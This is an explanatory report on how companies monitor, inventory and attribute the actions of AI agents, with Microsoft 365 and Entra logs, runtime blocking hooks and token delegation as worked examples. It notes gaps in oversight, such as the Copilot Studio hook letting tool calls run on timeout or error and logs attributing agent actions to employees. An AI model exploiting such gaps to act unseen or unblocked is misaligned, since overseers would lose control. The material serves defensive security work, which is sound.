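# Monitoring AI agents in companies: existing logs, runtime blocking and excessive permissions

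## AI agents in a company and the two ways of watching them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes replies, an agent can send a message, change a database record or open a support ticket. Companies have begun to connect agents to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, where they work with real credentials. Security teams therefore need to see what an agent did and, in some cases, stop an action before it takes effect.

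*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agentic AI system: the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A person typically sets the agent's goal, its privileges and the conditions that start it (its triggers). The agent then runs without continuous human intervention, and some agents start sub-agents for parts of the job. One example goal is to minimise a server's downtime, which leaves the model to work out the steps.

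### One payment, from mailbox to draft

A hypothetical accounts agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, looks up each supplier in a database and drafts a payment, which a person in finance then approves. The company keeps its mail in Microsoft 365. Microsoft publishes the format of the records its services produce, so the first half of the audit trail is easy to follow field by field.

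An invoice arrives and triggers the agent. A program called the harness gives the model instructions, context and a list of tools. The model has no connection to the mailbox, so it answers with a tool call, a request to an outside function such as "fetch the newest message". The harness executes the call, returns the result to the model and waits for the next call, until the job is done.

The harness needs a credential to fetch anything. Every account in a company's systems is an identity, whether it belongs to a person or to software (a non-human identity), and each identity has permissions that determine what it may read or change. The harness proves which identity it is using with a token, a string of characters that the company's identity system issues for a limited time. The token relies on an OAuth grant, which is a user's or administrator's earlier consent to let the application act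 on an account. If a user consented, the agent works on that user's behalf and within that user's access. If an administrator gave permissions to the application itself, no user needs to be present, and one token may give access to many mailboxes. Issuing the token creates the first record, an entry in the sign-in log. Microsoft's sample entry for a user's sign-in contains the user's name and address, the application's name and identifier, and the time.

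The harness now calls the mailbox through an API, an interface that programs use to make requests to one another. In Microsoft 365 this is Microsoft Graph, and reading one message can leave two records. One is an entry in the Graph activity log, which records each request. According to Microsoft's documentation, the entry includes the address requested, the permissions in the token, the service identity that made the request and an identifier for the sign-in. WithSecure's *Basic Logging and Attack Detection in Microsoft Graph* explains that an investigator can use the address to see which action the application attempted, and the token's time of issue to link the request to a sign-in.

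The other record is in the mailbox's audit log, which is the system's history of who did what to which object. The entry type is MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft switches on by default for users with an E3 or E5 licence. It shows only that a message was accessed, because Exchange writes the entry even when nothing indicates that anyone read the text. It can also mislead about who accessed the message. Red Canary, a security company, published a sample entry for software that reads mail under its own permissions. The entry's user field holds a person's e-mail address, while the client application's identifier, a long string further down, points to the software.

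The invoice contains a supplier's name, and the model generates a tool call to look up that supplier's details. The harness sends the call to an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and the server is the program that turns the call into a database query. If the server logs in to the database with its own account, the database's audit log records the query, the time and that account, but not the agent or the invoice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns more generally that tools perform many of an agent's actions and may work outside the boundary that the company monitors.

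Finally, the model fills in the payment's supplier number, bank account, amount and due date. The harness sends these to the accounting system's API under a service account, which is an identity for software. This service account only has permission to create drafts. The accounting system records the service account, the draft and the time in its change history.

One of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios shows why narrow permissions matter. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contract repositories. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access. The attacker can then modify contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action.

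By now one invoice has left entries in five logs. To read them together, a company can send them to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and searches them for signs of trouble. The SIEM can link the Graph request to the sign-in through a shared identifier. It may have little more than timestamps to link the e-mail to the database query, unless someone built the harness to pass one identifier through every step. Only the harness handled the whole sequence, from the text of the invoice to the last tool call, and whether it keeps a record of that sequence depends on how the company configured it.

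### Why an agent is neither an employee nor an ordinary service

Companies already manage identities in two ways, one for employees and one for services. They open an employee's account when the person joins, update it when the person changes jobs and close it when the person leaves. A service, such as a nightly backup program, gets its account when someone installs it, then runs for months and does what its code specifies. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that agents fit neither pattern because of three properties.

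First, agents are short-lived. An instance may exist for a single task, so a control that requires a person to register each agent beforehand will either delay the work or lead people to run the agent outside the control. Second, agents choose their own actions. The model picks the tool and composes the parameters while the job is running, so whoever wrote the access rules could not have listed the calls in advance, as they could for an ordinary service by reading its code. Third, companies often discover agents that were never provisioned through an official process. Anyone who can call an API can create an agent, and a control that covers only registered agents misses the rest.

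In the accounts example, the second property is the easiest to see. The tool for drafting payments is fixed, and a rule can permit or forbid its use, but the model chooses which supplier to pay, into which account and how much for each invoice. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network rule allowing an agent to reach the payments API does not limit which payments it can make. Companies often work around the poor fit by letting the agent use a person's credential, and every later log then attributes the agent's actions to that person.

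Oswal and Cadeddu work at Aurite AI, which builds a control system for agents and runs it in private pilots, and they say their paper is not an evaluation. They derive five runtime controls from the three properties. They also say the mismatch with employees and services "is not a matter of degree", which seems too strong. Employees also choose their own actions, and some cloud services run for only minutes. Identity systems for such services already exist, and Oswal and Cadeddu build on one. The combination is new: an agent has an employee's discretion, starts and stops like a process, and may not have been approved by anyone.

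Agents differ in how fully they combine the three properties. An accounts agent that the IT department built, registered and equipped with three tools is much like an ordinary service. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that checks inside the agent's program are enough when the set of actions is small and known in advance, the agent stays within one trusted environment, and no outsider will need proof of what it did. An agent that a salesperson assembled last week on a low-code platform may well have all three properties.

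### Two meanings of "agent", and two separate questions

The security industry used the word "agent" for monitoring software on a machine long before language models existed. The logs that record the actions of AI agents still use the word in this older sense. Microsoft, for example, documents a field for the type of agent that collected an event, and one of the examples is a Windows agent, which is software that collects events. "Sensor" is a clearer word for this kind of software.

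"Agentless monitoring" therefore means monitoring without an installed sensor, not without AI agents. It reads the records that platforms, identity systems and networks already produce, such as the five logs in the accounts example. Inline inspection makes an action wait until a check allows, denies or holds it.

Vendors often contrast monitoring with blocking. *Inline Enforcement vs Passive Monitoring* (2026), a page from Obsidian Security, which sells security for agents, correctly distinguishes the two by timing. Passive monitoring produces a log entry or an alert after an action, while inline enforcement returns a verdict before the action completes. Whether an action waits for a verdict does not depend on whether the company must install something next to the agent. All four combinations occur, so agentless monitoring and inline inspection are not opposites.

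| | The action does not wait | The action waits for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **No installation beside the agent** | A SIEM rule searches mailbox audit records | The agent platform's own hook sends each proposed tool call to a checking service |
| **Installation beside the agent** | A sensor on the server forwards events to a SIEM | A helper program supplies the agent's credential, and a policy service rules on each action |

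Elastic's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client* is an example of the first kind, a SIEM rule that needs no software installed on any machine. It searches existing audit records for successful MailItemsAccessed events, excluding those from a list of known client applications. An accounts agent whose application is missing from the list could set off an alert, but only after it had opened the mail.

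A sensor can be just as passive. If the accounts agent's harness runs on a company server, a collector on that server can forward a record of when the process started and which programs it launched. This covers local activity that a cloud service cannot log, without delaying it. Many sensors can also block activity, and when they do, they belong in the right-hand column.

The system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe requires software to be installed beside each agent and makes the agent wait for approval before each action. The software is a sidecar, a small helper program that obtains a credential that expires within minutes. The agent sends each request to a policy service, which checks the action and its details against the company's rules, and proceeds only if the service approves. The sidecar handles credentials and leaves decisions to the policy service, so it is not strictly a sensor.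 But the company still has to add it to every agent's deployment, which Oswal and Cadeddu call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met.

Blocking without a sensor is the remaining combination, which a simple contrast between light monitoring and heavy blocking leaves out. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents with little or no code, supports it. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, each time the agent considers using a tool, the platform sends a checking service the recent conversation, the outputs of earlier tools, the identities of the agent and the user, the proposed tool with its inputs, and the agent's generated reasoning for choosing it. The service returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the agent stops and the user gets a notice. An administrator sets this up by registering an application and entering the service's web address, without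 installing software on the machine where the agent runs.

A hook of this kind can still let an action through unchecked. If no verdict arrives within one second, the tool runs. It also runs by default if there is an error, though an administrator can choose to block it instead. These hooks exist only where a platform's maker has built them. Obsidian Security wrote in August 2026 that inline enforcement in production was available only for Microsoft Copilot and Claude, though this seems partly to describe the company's own product. According to the same page, inline enforcement cannot reach agents on laptops or in-house servers.

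One product can also both record and block. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes how Defender, the company's security product, inspects tool calls through the Copilot Studio hook and blocks suspicious ones before they run. According to other Microsoft documentation, Defender also detects custom agents built in Copilot Studio and makes their data searchable, which delays nothing. Directions on Microsoft (2025) lists inspection of all tool calls and logging of outbound ones as features of the same protection. An administrator can also separate the two functions by accident. If Defender is not connected to Microsoft 365, it still blocks tool calls, but the alerts never appear in the security team's portal.

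### How many companies run agents

Two surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of scale, though each involved a company that sells controls for agents or APIs. Baron (2026) reports on a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The access-management company Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions. 67% of respondents reported agents that automate tasks, and about half reported agents for each of research, programming and security monitoring. 18% reported no agents. The agents worked with internal applications or APIs at 56% of the organisations, with online business software at 49% and with data platforms at 37%, so the accounts agent works in a common setting. In a separate question, 15% said they had no agents in production. That share should be at least as high as the 18% with no agents of any kind, so differences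 of a few points in this survey are not reliable.

The later figures come from *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) by Salt Security, which sells API security. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点* (2026), Salt released the report on 13 October after questioning professionals at more than 380 organisations, and 86.4% of them had at least one agent running. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 60% had more than ten agents, while ITmedia reports that "more than half" had ten or more. About 77% said their agents set off chains of actions across other agents, tools and APIs.

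Salt also has data that do not come from survey answers. MCP-related infrastructure appeared in 21.6% of its customers' environments in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. Because these are all customers of one security vendor, the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves. The survey percentages have a different weakness, since respondents could count only the agents they knew about.

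## How organisations find and list their AI agents

An inventory of agents shows a security team which agents exist, whom to call about each one and what to switch off if something goes wrong. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, a team without an inventory cannot tell who built an agent, whether it is still in use, which data it reads or whether anyone reviewed it.

### What an entry has to contain

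The table below compares a completed entry for the accounts agent with the record a developer creates when registering an agent with Microsoft. Microsoft's interface is a test version, so the record's fields may change.

| Field | The accounts agent | Microsoft's registration record |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable | A list of owners, or the application that manages the agent |
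| Purpose | Draft payments from suppliers' invoices | A free-text description |
| Model and version | The language model and its release | No field for the model |
| Tools | Read mail, look up a supplier, create a draft | Optional, in an attached "agent card" |
| Credentials | Mailbox grant, database account, service account | A link to the agent's Microsoft identity |
| Reachable data | Every message in the mailbox, every supplier's record | No field |
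| Start date | The day it first ran on real invoices | Date of creation |
| Retirement date | The day someone must renew it or remove it | No field |

Reachable data means everything the agent's credentials give it access to, which is usually more than it reads on a normal day. The model and version matter because a model update can change an agent's behaviour even if its tools and permissions stay the same. Someone investigating a wrong payment needs to know which model produced it.

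One vendor's identity system cannot supply the whole entry. Of the three credentials in the credentials row, only the mailbox grant is certain to be in Microsoft's system, because the database and the accounting software may each keep their own accounts.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose a company runs the accounts agent's template a thousand times in a month, once for each invoice. The owner, tools and credentials are the same every time, so one entry describes all the runs. RebelAdmin, a blog about Microsoft's identity system, similarly describes running several copies of the same code at once as scaling, which does not require a new identity.

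If a thousand employees each get a copy of an agent that reads their own mailbox, each copy can reach different data. Microsoft recommends one identity for each agent. Microsoft's *Agent identity blueprints* explains that a company can create many agents of one type from a shared template, called a blueprint, and that each agent has its own identity and permissions. Datadog Security Labs puts the limit at 250 identities per blueprint in one tenant, which is a company's own area of Microsoft's cloud. A thousand personal copies would therefore need at least four blueprints.

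Sub-agents are harder to list. For an orchestrator, an agent that activates specialised workers depending on the task, Microsoft's design guidance gives each worker role an identity, and a separate blueprint if another team or platform runs the workers. But many sub-agents exist for only a few seconds and use the credentials of the agent that started them. Their entries would be out of date before anyone read them, so it makes more sense to note in the parent agent's entry that it starts sub-agents.

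Some agents arrive inside purchased software, for example when a supplier of customer-service software adds a feature that answers tickets and issues refunds. The company that bought the software did not build the agent, may not know which model it uses, and may have only ticked a box on a settings page to turn it on. The agent still acts on the company's data, so it needs an entry in the list with the supplier's name, and its owner should be the employee responsible for the product.

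A workable rule for all these cases is to make a new entry whenever the owner, the credentials or the data the agent can reach differ. Other rules give very different totals. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports 58,000 active users inside Microsoft for Cowork, one of the company's newer agents, which Microsoft counts as a single agent. If a survey doesn't define an agent, companies' answers about how many they have cannot be compared.

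### Where agents leave traces

Few agents are labelled as agents, so a company has to look for them in records it keeps for other reasons. OAuth consent records are a convenient place to start, because the identity system lists every application that holds a grant, along with its permissions. The list includes the accounts agent and the note-taking assistant that somebody in sales connected to a calendar. It does not show which applications contain a language model, so someone has to look up the unfamiliar names. It also leaves out agents that log in with an API key, a fixed secret string that needs no consent.

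Consent records show which applications have been granted access, and the audit logs of business applications show which ones have used it. An unfamiliar client application in the mailbox or sales database logs is worth investigating as a possible agent. These logs miss any agent that has not run since the oldest entry, and they attribute the actions of an agent that works through an employee's account to the employee.

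Cloud configuration is the record of everything a company has set up with a provider such as Amazon or Google, including hosted agents, small programs, service accounts and permissions to call a model. A scan of this record can find an agent that someone built but never ran. It will not identify a harness on an ordinary virtual server, because the harness looks like any other program, and it cannot reach a cloud account that an employee opened with a credit card.

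Network records can reveal the harness on that server. Before a machine contacts a model provider, it usually looks up the provider's address in the domain name system (DNS), and the company can log these lookups. But an employee who opens a chatbot in a browser may cause the same lookups as an agent. The logs also don't show agents inside purchased software, because those agents contact the model from the supplier's network. Microsoft is adding agent discovery to Global Secure Access, its network security product. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's manuals, shows a new page on the feature in June 2026, marked as a preview.

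Some agents run on laptops, where they can read files and execute code without using a cloud service that the company manages. Device-management software and sensors can list the programs on each machine. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes a Microsoft page for finding these agents, which is also a preview. In May 2026 it covered Windows devices and one agent program, OpenClaw, with plans to add others such as GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. A search for known programs will always lag behind new ones, and it will not find a script that an analyst wrote. The company also cannot search laptops that it does not manage.

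Code repositories may contain that script. Searching them for agent software libraries or MCP server configuration files often also turns up the model's name, the tools and the instructions, which fills in fields that no log contains. But code in a repository may never have run, or may have stopped running a year ago. Agents from low-code platforms often have no code in a repository.

A company can look for agents through the MCP servers they use. If the company finds the server that queries its supplier database, the server's logs may show which programs connect to it. But the number of MCP servers is a poor estimate of the number of agents, because one server can serve dozens of agents and agents that call an API directly don't appear in the logs.

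Vendors' agent registries usually give the most complete entries, because the platform that runs the agents already records each agent's name, creator and tools. They cover only the platforms that the vendor supports.

### Microsoft's registry

Microsoft's registry is part of Agent 365, its product for managing agents, which became generally available in May 2026. Microsoft describes the registry as a unified inventory of all an organisation's agents, including those made by other companies. Seeing the list requires an administrator role but no particular licence, while applying identity controls to the agents requires a specific licence.

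The registry automatically collects data on agents from supported Microsoft platforms, and developers can register an agent through an API. A connection to Amazon's or Google's cloud, which was in preview in May, imports the agents there. When an employee wants to publish an agent to the whole company, an administrator reviews its description, owner, data and tools before publishing or rejecting it. According to the administrator's manual, an administrator can later block the agent, delete it or give it a new owner, and can export the whole inventory to a file.

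Microsoft's own publications list exceptions to "all agents". Some older blueprints may be missing until someone registers them. According to a footnote in Pozin and Baroudi, an agent's details vary with the platform it came from, and some agents have only a subset of the fields. Microsoft also replaced the registration API in June 2026. In *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*, it warned customers that agents registered only through the old API would stop working unless someone registered them again by 15 June.

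Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026) claims that no Microsoft admin centre shows every agent. The Microsoft 365 admin center counts published agents, the Power Platform admin center includes drafts, the Teams admin center covers agents made for Teams, and agents in SharePoint are files that someone has to search for site by site. Orchestry sells a competing inventory, so it has a reason to stress the gaps. Still, Microsoft's slide deck *Agent 365* lists published Copilot Studio agents first among its supported types, which fits Orchestry's distinction between published agents and drafts.

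Microsoft is also a large user of the registry. Redmond Channel Partner reports that the company has hundreds of thousands of agents and uses the registry to find duplicates and agents that are unused or have no owner. Microsoft staff still check the registry for accuracy and work with the product teams to resolve discrepancies.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

A company that has searched two sources can estimate how many agents both missed. Suppose it finds 120 agents in consent records and 90 in network records, with 60 appearing in both. The company then knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents.

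Consent records contained 60 of the 90 agents in the network records, or two thirds. If they contain the same share of all agents, then the 120 agents in the consent records are two thirds of the total, which is 120 × 90 / 60 = 180. The two sets of records together contain 150 agents, so about 30 are in neither. Ecologists use the same calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to estimate the size of an animal population from animals they catch, mark and release.

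"Two thirds of the 90" implies "two thirds of all agents" only if the two sources are independent, meaning that an agent's appearance in one does not change its chance of appearing in the other. The next table shows what happens when they are not independent. In each row, the true total is 180 agents, and the sources find 120 and 90 of them.

| Agents in both sources | Known agents | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
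|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 130 | 135 | 5 | 50 |
| 60 | 150 | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 180 | 360 | 180 | 0 |

In the first row, both sources tend to find the same easy-to-find agents, such as those the IT department set up through the normal process. The large overlap makes the estimate far too low. This is the dangerous error, because a company with 50 unseen agents would conclude that it had found nearly all of them. In the last row, the sources cover different places, as a scan of laptops and a scan of cloud configuration do. They share few agents, so the estimate is double the true number even though the company has found every agent.

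Poor matching also pushes the estimate up. If consent records call an agent "Invoice Helper" and the network records contain only a server's address, someone may count one agent as two, which shrinks the overlap between the sources. An agent that neither source could detect, such as one on an employee's private laptop, has no effect on the calculation. A statistician can model some of the dependence between sources if there are three or more, but an estimate from only two is best treated as a rough signal of whether to keep looking.

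### What surveys found about unknown agents

According to a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) press release of 21 April, 82% of enterprises had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The headline makes a different claim, that 82% "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), published a week later, words the finding more exactly, as the discovery of at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT had not known about.

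The finding is weaker than the headline because a single discovery in a year is enough to put a company among the 82%, and an agent is no longer unknown once the security team has discovered it. "Workflow" may also include automation that doesn't use a language model. A company that never searches will discover nothing and be counted in the other 18%, so a high figure could partly reflect good searching. The headline could still be true, since a company that has just found one forgotten agent has little reason to think it was the last.

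Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for the survey of 418 IT and security professionals and helped write the questions. Token makes a stronger claim than the Alliance does. In *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, on Token's website, Simko (2026) writes that the agents were "created entirely without the knowledge" of security, IT or governance teams. Under the Alliance's wording, a governance team could still have approved an agent that IT did not know about.

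In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents. The Alliance treats this as a mismatch with the 82% who had discovered an agent they didn't know about. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents (68 + 82 − 100) reported both high confidence and a discovery. Someone who found an unknown agent and later improved the search could sincerely report both, but high confidence is harder to defend for people who were surprised several times.

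Survey respondents most often reported finding unexpected agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Business software with built-in automation and developers' own workflows followed at 40% each. Consent records alone would miss many of these agents, and finding the scripts in particular calls for searching code and machines.

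The Alliance separately surveyed 445 professionals for the security company Zenity. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) reports that 54% said they had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and that only 5% of organisations centralised adoption. The range is wide enough to group a company with one unsanctioned agent with a company that has ninety. As in Salt Security's survey, the count leaves out agents that nobody had found, so "unsanctioned" here means known but unapproved.

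The evidence on unauthorised MCP servers is weaker. Salt Security found MCP-related infrastructure at about a fifth of its customers, but the figure does not separate approved servers from unapproved ones.

### Whether the inventory has to come first

Mike Powers, who administers AI at Microsoft, told Redmond Channel Partner that managing agents "begins with having a complete inventory", after which security and compliance become much easier. The Cloud Security Alliance also puts the inventory first. It says many companies let agents work freely within limits and step in only for exceptions. They cannot set limits for an agent they do not know about, so that agent never triggers an exception and nobody steps in.

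Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, disagrees, saying in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that "you don't need to start with a complete inventory." He sees an agent as a familiar problem because it is a new identity with broad credentials and no defined role. He would rather a company set one boundary this quarter than a perfect policy next year. He advises picking the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm the company most, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and limiting it to those.

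Both positions involve commercial interests. Microsoft sells the registry, a seller of discovery tools paid for the Alliance's survey, and Illumio sells software that restricts what systems can connect to.

Nandakumara seems right that controls should not wait for a complete inventory. The overlap estimate cannot confirm that an inventory is complete, so waiting would delay controls indefinitely. Microsoft ranks its agents by permissions, connections and use. However, the agent with the most dangerous access may be one that nobody has listed. A company can close much of this gap by starting from the data. For example, it can list every identity that can read the payroll database and find out which ones belong to agents. This smaller inventory takes days and can expose an unknown agent where it would do the most harm. Nandakumara does want each agent's owner recorded from the start, since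 he says an agent whose owner nobody can name should not be in production.

### Retiring agents and abandoned pilots

Suppose the finance department tested an early version of the accounts agent in spring, then stopped using it. Nobody formally ended the pilot, so its access was never withdrawn. Its tokens have expired, but the harness can request new ones while the OAuth grant and the application's own secret remain valid. The database account also still works. Anyone who obtains these credentials can read the mailbox and the supplier records, and colleagues are unlikely to notice odd behaviour in an agent they have forgotten.

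Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning AI agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them, according to a survey funded by Token Security and reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Clear documentation of what agents are for (59%) and permission reviews (68%) were more common. The survey does not show how many abandoned pilots still have working credentials, which a company can learn only by checking its own pilots.

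An inventory helps if someone compares it with other records. Orchestry flags an agent as "orphaned" when its owner is no longer an active user, and as "stale" when it shows no recent activity. The orphaned flag is the more reliable warning, because an agent that prepares the annual accounts may be idle for eleven months and still be needed. Pozin and Baroudi mention rules that expire inactive agents, but the first standard rules in Agent 365 only install Microsoft's own agents and find new owners for agents that have none.

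When retiring an agent, it is sensible to block it first, because a block is easy to reverse if a department complains. Someone then has to revoke its OAuth grant, delete its API keys, and close its accounts in the database and the accounting system. Deleting the agent from a registry does not necessarily remove the grants, keys and accounts it has in other companies' software.

An agent identity in Microsoft's system has no credentials of its own and obtains tokens through its blueprint. If a company deletes one of forty agents that share a blueprint, the blueprint's credential has to keep working for the other thirty-nine. Whoever deletes the last agent should check that the blueprint and its credential are deleted too.

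When an agent is retired, its inventory entry should stay, with the retirement date filled in. Orchestry keeps deleted agents on its list with the status "Deleted", so that an investigator who finds an unfamiliar identifier in a log months later can look up which agent it belonged to.

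## Telling an agent's actions from a person's

Attribution means establishing whether a person or software took an action and, if it was software, which agent it was and on whose behalf it acted. For example, if the accounts agent drafts a payment to the wrong supplier, an investigator who opens the accounting system's change history needs to answer these questions about the draft.

A log can answer one of these questions without answering the others. If only programs can use an account, an entry under that account rules out a person. But if six agents share the account, the investigator still doesn't know which one to switch off. Even when the agent is known, the investigator needs to find out who was directing it, because an intruder who signs in with an employee's password can use a legitimate agent. As Graeber points out in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent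 ID*, whether an assistive agent is helpful depends on whom it is working for.

### One log entry under four identities

The table uses invented names to show the entry for the same draft payment under four arrangements. The last column comes from the January 2026 survey that Aembit paid for, in which Baron asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action.

| Arrangement | Entry in the change history | Organisations reporting it |
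|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | 09:14, accounts-agent, created draft 5512 | 36% |
| An application or workload identity | 09:14, finance-automation, created draft 5512 | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 09:14, svc-finance, created draft 5512 | 43% |
| An employee's account | 09:14, maria.lopez, created draft 5512 | 31% |

The first entry shows that software created the draft and which agent it was. It doesn't show whom the agent acted for, and there may be no such person, since an incoming invoice triggers the accounts agent. The investigator would then look up the agent's owner in the inventory.

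A workload identity belongs to a running application. The application "finance-automation" might run both the accounts agent and another agent that reminds customers of unpaid bills. The log entry rules out a person, but the investigator needs the application's own records to find out which agent acted. If the application runs only one agent, a workload identity is as good as a dedicated identity.

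Several programs may use "svc-finance", and a few employees may know its password. A reader therefore can't answer any of the three questions from the third entry, including whether a person was involved.

The fourth entry is the most misleading because it looks complete, even though Maria Lopez may have been away when the agent created the draft. The entry would be the same whether she typed the payment herself, told the agent to draft it, or connected the agent to her account months ago and forgot about it. The agent also inherits Maria's permissions, which is a separate problem.

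The survey shares, including the 12% who were unsure, add up to 174%, so many respondents chose more than one arrangement. The answers don't fully support Baron's heading for these results, "Most AI Agents Do Not Operate as Distinct Identities", because the survey counted organisations, not agents, and an application identity can belong to a single agent. It is safer to conclude that agents act under people's names at nearly a third of the organisations.

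### Delegation puts both names in one token

When an agent works for different employees, each log entry should name both the agent and the employee it was acting for. The token that the agent presents can supply both names. *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else. With impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, and any system that receives it treats the agent as that employee. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the employee.

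Suppose Maria asks the accounts agent, in a chat window, to draft a payment. A delegated token comes about in these steps:

1. Maria signs in, and the chat application receives a token with Maria as its subject. In the exchange, this is the subject token.
2. The agent obtains a token with itself as the subject. This is the actor token.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorization server, which is the part of the identity system that issues tokens. It also specifies the system it wants to reach and the access it needs there.
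4. The server validates both tokens. Maria's token may include a "may_act" field that identifies who may act for her, and the server can use it to decide whether to allow the exchange.
5. The server issues a new token that contains both identities.
6. The agent presents the new token to the accounting system.

A simplified version of the new token looks like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "company-identity-system",
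  "aud":   "accounting-system",
  "exp":   1791367200,
  "scope": "drafts.create",
  "sub":   "maria.lopez",
  "act":   { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
}
```

The fields are called claims. The first two give the token's issuer and the system it is meant for. The third is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. The scope limits what the token allows. "Sub" is the subject, the person for whom the agent acts, and "act" is the actor, the agent. Issuers typically sign tokens so that recipients can detect any alteration.

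The actor token is optional, but if the harness sends only Maria's token, delegation is impossible. The new token then has Maria as its subject and no "act" claim, so it identifies only Maria to every system that receives it. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token contains both identities.

Delegation can also cover a chain of programs. When the accounts agent looks up a supplier, the database's log shows only the MCP server's account. If the MCP server exchanged the agent's token for one of its own, the new token could contain a nested claim:

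```
"act": { "sub": "supplier-mcp-server",
         "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" } }
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside. When the database decides whether to allow a request, under the standard it may consider only the top-level claims, including the subject, and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information, so they can help an investigator afterwards, but the database can't refuse a query on the grounds that the accounts agent started the chain.

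The log may omit the agent's name even when the token contains it. If the accounting system copies only the token's subject into its change history, the entry again reads "maria.lopez". An entry can also appear after Maria has signed out. The exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so the agent may be able to keep working until the new token expires.

An "act" claim also doesn't prove that an AI agent was involved. In one example by Jones and colleagues, the actor is an administrator acting for a user. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to classify actors by type. The draft proposes a way to do both. It has a single author and expires on 1 November 2026.

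Auth0, an identity platform, has already adopted the draft. In its version of the exchange, the user remains the subject, the agent appears in the "act" claim, and a nested claim shows the application where the request began. Other claims specify each one's type, so a system that receives the token can tell an agent from an administrator.

### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, the identity system behind Microsoft 365, has a separate kind of identity for agents. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent begins to act for a user. The user signs in to an application, which passes the user's token to the agent's blueprint. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra, which returns a second token for use in the exchange.

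The resulting token holds the same information as the RFC 8693 example, but in different fields. An agent can also act without a user, either under its own identity or through a user account that the company created for it. According to Microsoft, the tokens differ as follows:

| Field | Agent acts for an employee | Agent acts as itself | Agent uses its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of subject (idtyp) | user | app | user |
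| Subject's identifier (oid) | The employee | The agent | The agent's user account |
| Acting application (azp or appid) | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Code describing the actor (xms_act_fct) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Code describing the subject (xms_sub_fct) | No agent code listed | 11 | 13 |

The type of subject, shown in the first row, is "user" in two of the three cases, including one in which no person takes part. A monitoring rule that checks only this field would classify an agent with its own user account as an employee. The actor's code is more reliable, because 11 stands for an agent identity in every case. The code field can hold several numbers in any order, such as "3 9 11" in Microsoft's sample, so a rule has to look for 11 among them.

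The tokens can also include the identifier of the agent's parent application. Microsoft recommends logging this identifier but not using it to grant access, since many agents may share one parent.

Entra's logs contain a property called agentType that helps distinguish agents' actions from people's. Microsoft explains that any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved. An administrator can filter the sign-in logs with the "Is Agent" setting, which is useful because agents' sign-ins may be spread across all four of these logs. A separate property in the audit log links each agent to its blueprint.

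Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the audit log distinguishes agents from other identities. In its FAQ, Microsoft says that audit logs don't do this "by default" and advises administrators to look up each identity separately. That answer may be older than the agentType property. Another possible explanation is that programs receive two of the property's values, including the one for an agent's user account, only if they use a special setting in the request. An administrator can check whether the log identifies agents by looking up an entry from an agent whose activity is already known.

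The distinction is missing from the Graph activity log, which records the accounts agent's requests to the mailbox. According to the same list of questions, an agent appears there as an ordinary application and an agent's user account as an ordinary user, so an investigator has to match the entry with the sign-in log to learn that it was an agent. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules and dashboards don't recognise the new agentType values. It rates the effort of updating them as low, because the company needs no new logging system.

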